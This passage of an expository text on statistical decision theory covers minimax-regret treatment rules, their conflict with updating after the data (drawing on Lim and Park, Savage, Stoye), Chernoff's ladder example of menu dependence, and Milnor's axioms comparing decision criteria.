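*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* works out both for the trial on volunteers, where the trial effect m is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the target effect lies within 2 of it. Let w be the probability that m is 1, given the estimate. If the planner treats a share a of the patients and nature picks the target effect after seeing the estimate, the largest expected regret is

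w · max{ 3(1 − a), a } + (1 − w) · max{ 1 − a, 3a }

This is lowest at a = 0.75 if w is above 1/2 and at a = 0.25 if w is below it. After the data, then, the planner takes the more likely value of m and applies Manski's share to it. Before the data, with a noise level of 1, one of the optimal rules was to treat with probability 0.87 after a positive estimate and 0.13 after a negative one. Each rule does well by its own standard and badly by the other's:

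| Share treated after a positive / negative estimate | Nature moves before the data | Nature moves after the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 / 0.13 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If nature moves first, its choice for each value of m must be the same for every estimate the trial might produce. If it moves second, it can adjust the target effect to the estimate, so the planner has more to guard against. The two procedures agree in this problem only when the target effect is certain to have the same sign as m. They agree more often if the planner may not randomise. In that case they agree whenever the trial is noisy enough for the simple threshold rule to be optimal before the trial.

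Here the best rule still divides the patients or randomises after the data are in, although a Bayesian never needs to randomise. Savage had already argued that mixing after an observation need not be a mistake. Any decision problem could be the one that remains after some observation, so if mixing is ever appropriate, it can be appropriate then.

Lim and Park ask whether a decision maker would still want to follow the minimax-regret rule after seeing the data. One of their examples, taken from Stoye, has 1,100 patients. The old treatment succeeds in 550 of 1,000 and the new one in 99 of 100, so the new treatment's estimated success rate is 44 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2. If the design called for assigning each patient by coin toss, the minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by adding its own successes to the other's failures, and chooses the one with the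 higher score. The new treatment scores 99 + 450 = 549 and the old one 550 + 1 = 551, so the planner must keep the old treatment.

Choosing the old treatment is still a Bayes choice against nature's distribution, updated on the data. But Lim and Park prove that every worst-case distribution in this problem puts all its probability on success rates that differ by about 2.3 percentage points. To agree with the rule, the planner would have to believe the difference is that small after observing a difference of 44 points.

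Tossing a fair coin for each of 1,100 patients would practically never produce groups of 1,000 and 100, so what the rule does with such data has almost no effect on its expected regret. But Lim and Park also find milder cases in a real experiment. It tested whether Saudi men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service after being told how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who got the information signed up, against 1 of the 16 who did not. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.041 in favour of the information, yet the points favour withholding it by 24 to 22. The points system treats a failure in one group as equivalent to a success in the other, which makes sense if the two success rates add up to 1, as they do in the worst case. Here both rates are low, and the larger group loses points because its size gives it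 more failures.

Lim and Park count 18 subgroups in which a test at the 10% level supports giving the information but the minimax-regret rule leads to withholding it. They looked at many overlapping subgroups, so some of these results may be due to chance, but the two rules still disagree in all 18.

Their other example does not need extreme data. A planner has two studies, each with a standard error of 1. The first study's effect can differ from the target effect by up to 2, and the second's by up to 1. The minimax-regret rule uses only the second study, so the planner rejects the policy if the estimates are 5 and −0.05. But if the target effect were about 2, each estimate could be only about one standard error from its mean, so most analysts would adopt the policy.

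Savage noticed the same difficulty in the group version of the rule. Peter is certain that 55% of an electorate voted yes, and Paul is certain that 55% voted no. They must place a joint bet on the result and agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots. Each initially sees a chance of only about 0.0008 that the sample will mislead them, but once it is drawn, one of them is sure that it has. Savage thought this a serious objection when the members of the group are imaginary, because real people will not honour a disappointing contract that they never made.

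Lim and Park propose criteria that avoid the conflict. The decision maker needs a probability distribution over the possible data, but not over the states. For each possible data set, they also specify which beliefs about the state they would then consider, for example all those that fit within a confidence interval. They choose the rule with the lowest average, over the data, of the largest expected regret under those beliefs. By construction, this rule is optimal after every data set. In the treatment problem with a symmetric confidence interval, the rule is to choose the treatment with the higher success rate. However, it loses the original criterion's guarantee, because it no longer minimises the largest expected regret over all states. The original criterion still makes sense for a regulator who can publish an approval rule and be held to it, but its guarantee is of little use to someone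 who will reconsider when the results arrive, because it holds only if they keep to the rule.

### An act that nobody takes

Herman Chernoff raised an objection in 1954 that has nothing to do with timing. Adding an option can change the minimax-regret choice among the old ones, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose the person could also carry a heavy and valuable load up the ladder, for a payoff of +10 if it is sound and −100 if it is defective. The best payoff with a sound ladder rises from 1 to 10, and with it the regret of the other two acts:

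| Regret | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | 0 | 11 |
| Use it | 9 | 9 |
| Carry the load | 99 | 0 |

Using the ladder without the load now has a regret of 9 in both states. If the ladder is defective with a probability between 1/11 and 2/11, neither of the other acts has an expected regret below 9, so V is 9 and the person uses the ladder for certain. Before, they threw it away with probability 9/11. Their choice has changed even though they have learned nothing about the ladder and do not carry the load.

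The change is gradual. If carrying the load has a payoff of G when the ladder is sound, where G is between 1 and 10, the person uses the ladder without the load with probability (G + 1)/11 and otherwise throws the ladder away. Although they never carry the load, each extra unit of G raises the probability that they risk using the ladder by 1/11.

The reversal in preference does not depend on randomising. Someone who must pick a single act would throw the ladder away rather than use it, and would also throw it away rather than carry the load. Offered all three acts, they would use the ladder, because the largest regret from using it is 9, while the largest regret from throwing it away rises to 11.

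Savage compared this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher has geese. He accepted that the minimax-regret rule therefore cannot claim to find the best act, but replied that nobody claims it does and that people use it as a rule of thumb where they have no workable idea of "best". He did not find the effect strange for a group. A committee that was about to order chicken might well settle on duck once some members started hoping for goose. In the ladder example, a member who is sure the ladder is sound gives up 2 units by throwing it away in the original problem and 11 in the new one, so it seems natural for the compromise to move towards that member.

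For one person, neither answer is fully satisfying. Savage's defence of the rule also depended on V being small, and here V has risen from 1.64 to 9. The rule doesn't specify which acts belong on the list, so whoever uses it has to decide.

### Which requirements can a criterion meet?

In 1954, John Milnor compared criteria for games against nature by asking which axioms each one satisfies. Under minimax regret, the ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available, and three simple requirements show the advantage of allowing this. The comparison includes the payoff criterion and the old rule that treats all states as equally likely.

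| Requirement | Regret | Payoff | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Splitting a state into identical copies changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding an act that is not chosen changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |

The payoff criterion fails the first requirement, as the tax and bonus in the three-coin problem showed. Assigning equal probabilities to the states fails the second. If the only states are "sound" and "defective", the ladder is defective with probability 1/2 and the person throws it away. If the person divides "sound" into five states by colour of paint, the probability of a defect falls to 1/6 and they use the ladder.

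A Bayesian with their own prior meets all three requirements, because splitting a state only divides its probability among the copies. This agrees with Savage, who replied to Chernoff that anyone who ranks acts consistently, regardless of which other acts are available, and obeys his sure-thing principle has in effect adopted personal probabilities. Roughly, under this principle, states in which two acts have the same result should not affect the choice between them. The payoff criterion ranks acts consistently but violates the sure-thing principle.

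Later work narrows this objection to minimax regret. Lim and Park, who cite Hayashi (2008) and Stoye (2011) for the failure of menu independence, restate the axioms that Stoye used to characterise a version of the criterion with a set of priors. Under one of them, a weaker form of the third requirement, adding acts cannot change the choice among the old ones, unless it displaces them all, as long as in each state some old act is still a best act. The condition does not cover the addition of carrying the load, which is the only best act when the ladder is sound. An extra act with a payoff of −9 if the ladder is defective and 0 if it is sound would leave the original solution unchanged, since it is best in neither state and its expected regret against nature's old mixture is 25/11, above V.

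Another of Stoye's axioms covers cases where a coin toss first decides whether a person gets to choose or receives a fixed act. It requires that a person who gets to choose make the same choice they would have made without the toss. Minimax regret satisfies the axiom because the fixed act cancels out of every comparison and all regrets shrink in the same proportion. The payoff criterion can violate it because the fixed act may yield the most in the states where a risky choice yields the least.

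Lim and Park's criterion for regret satisfies these axioms and two more. The first requires full menu independence for acts whose payoffs depend only on the data. The second requires that the choice after one set of data not depend on what the rule would have done after another. Ordinary minimax regret violates the second because it averages a rule's performance over all the data that could have occurred, including data that the decision maker knows did not occur.
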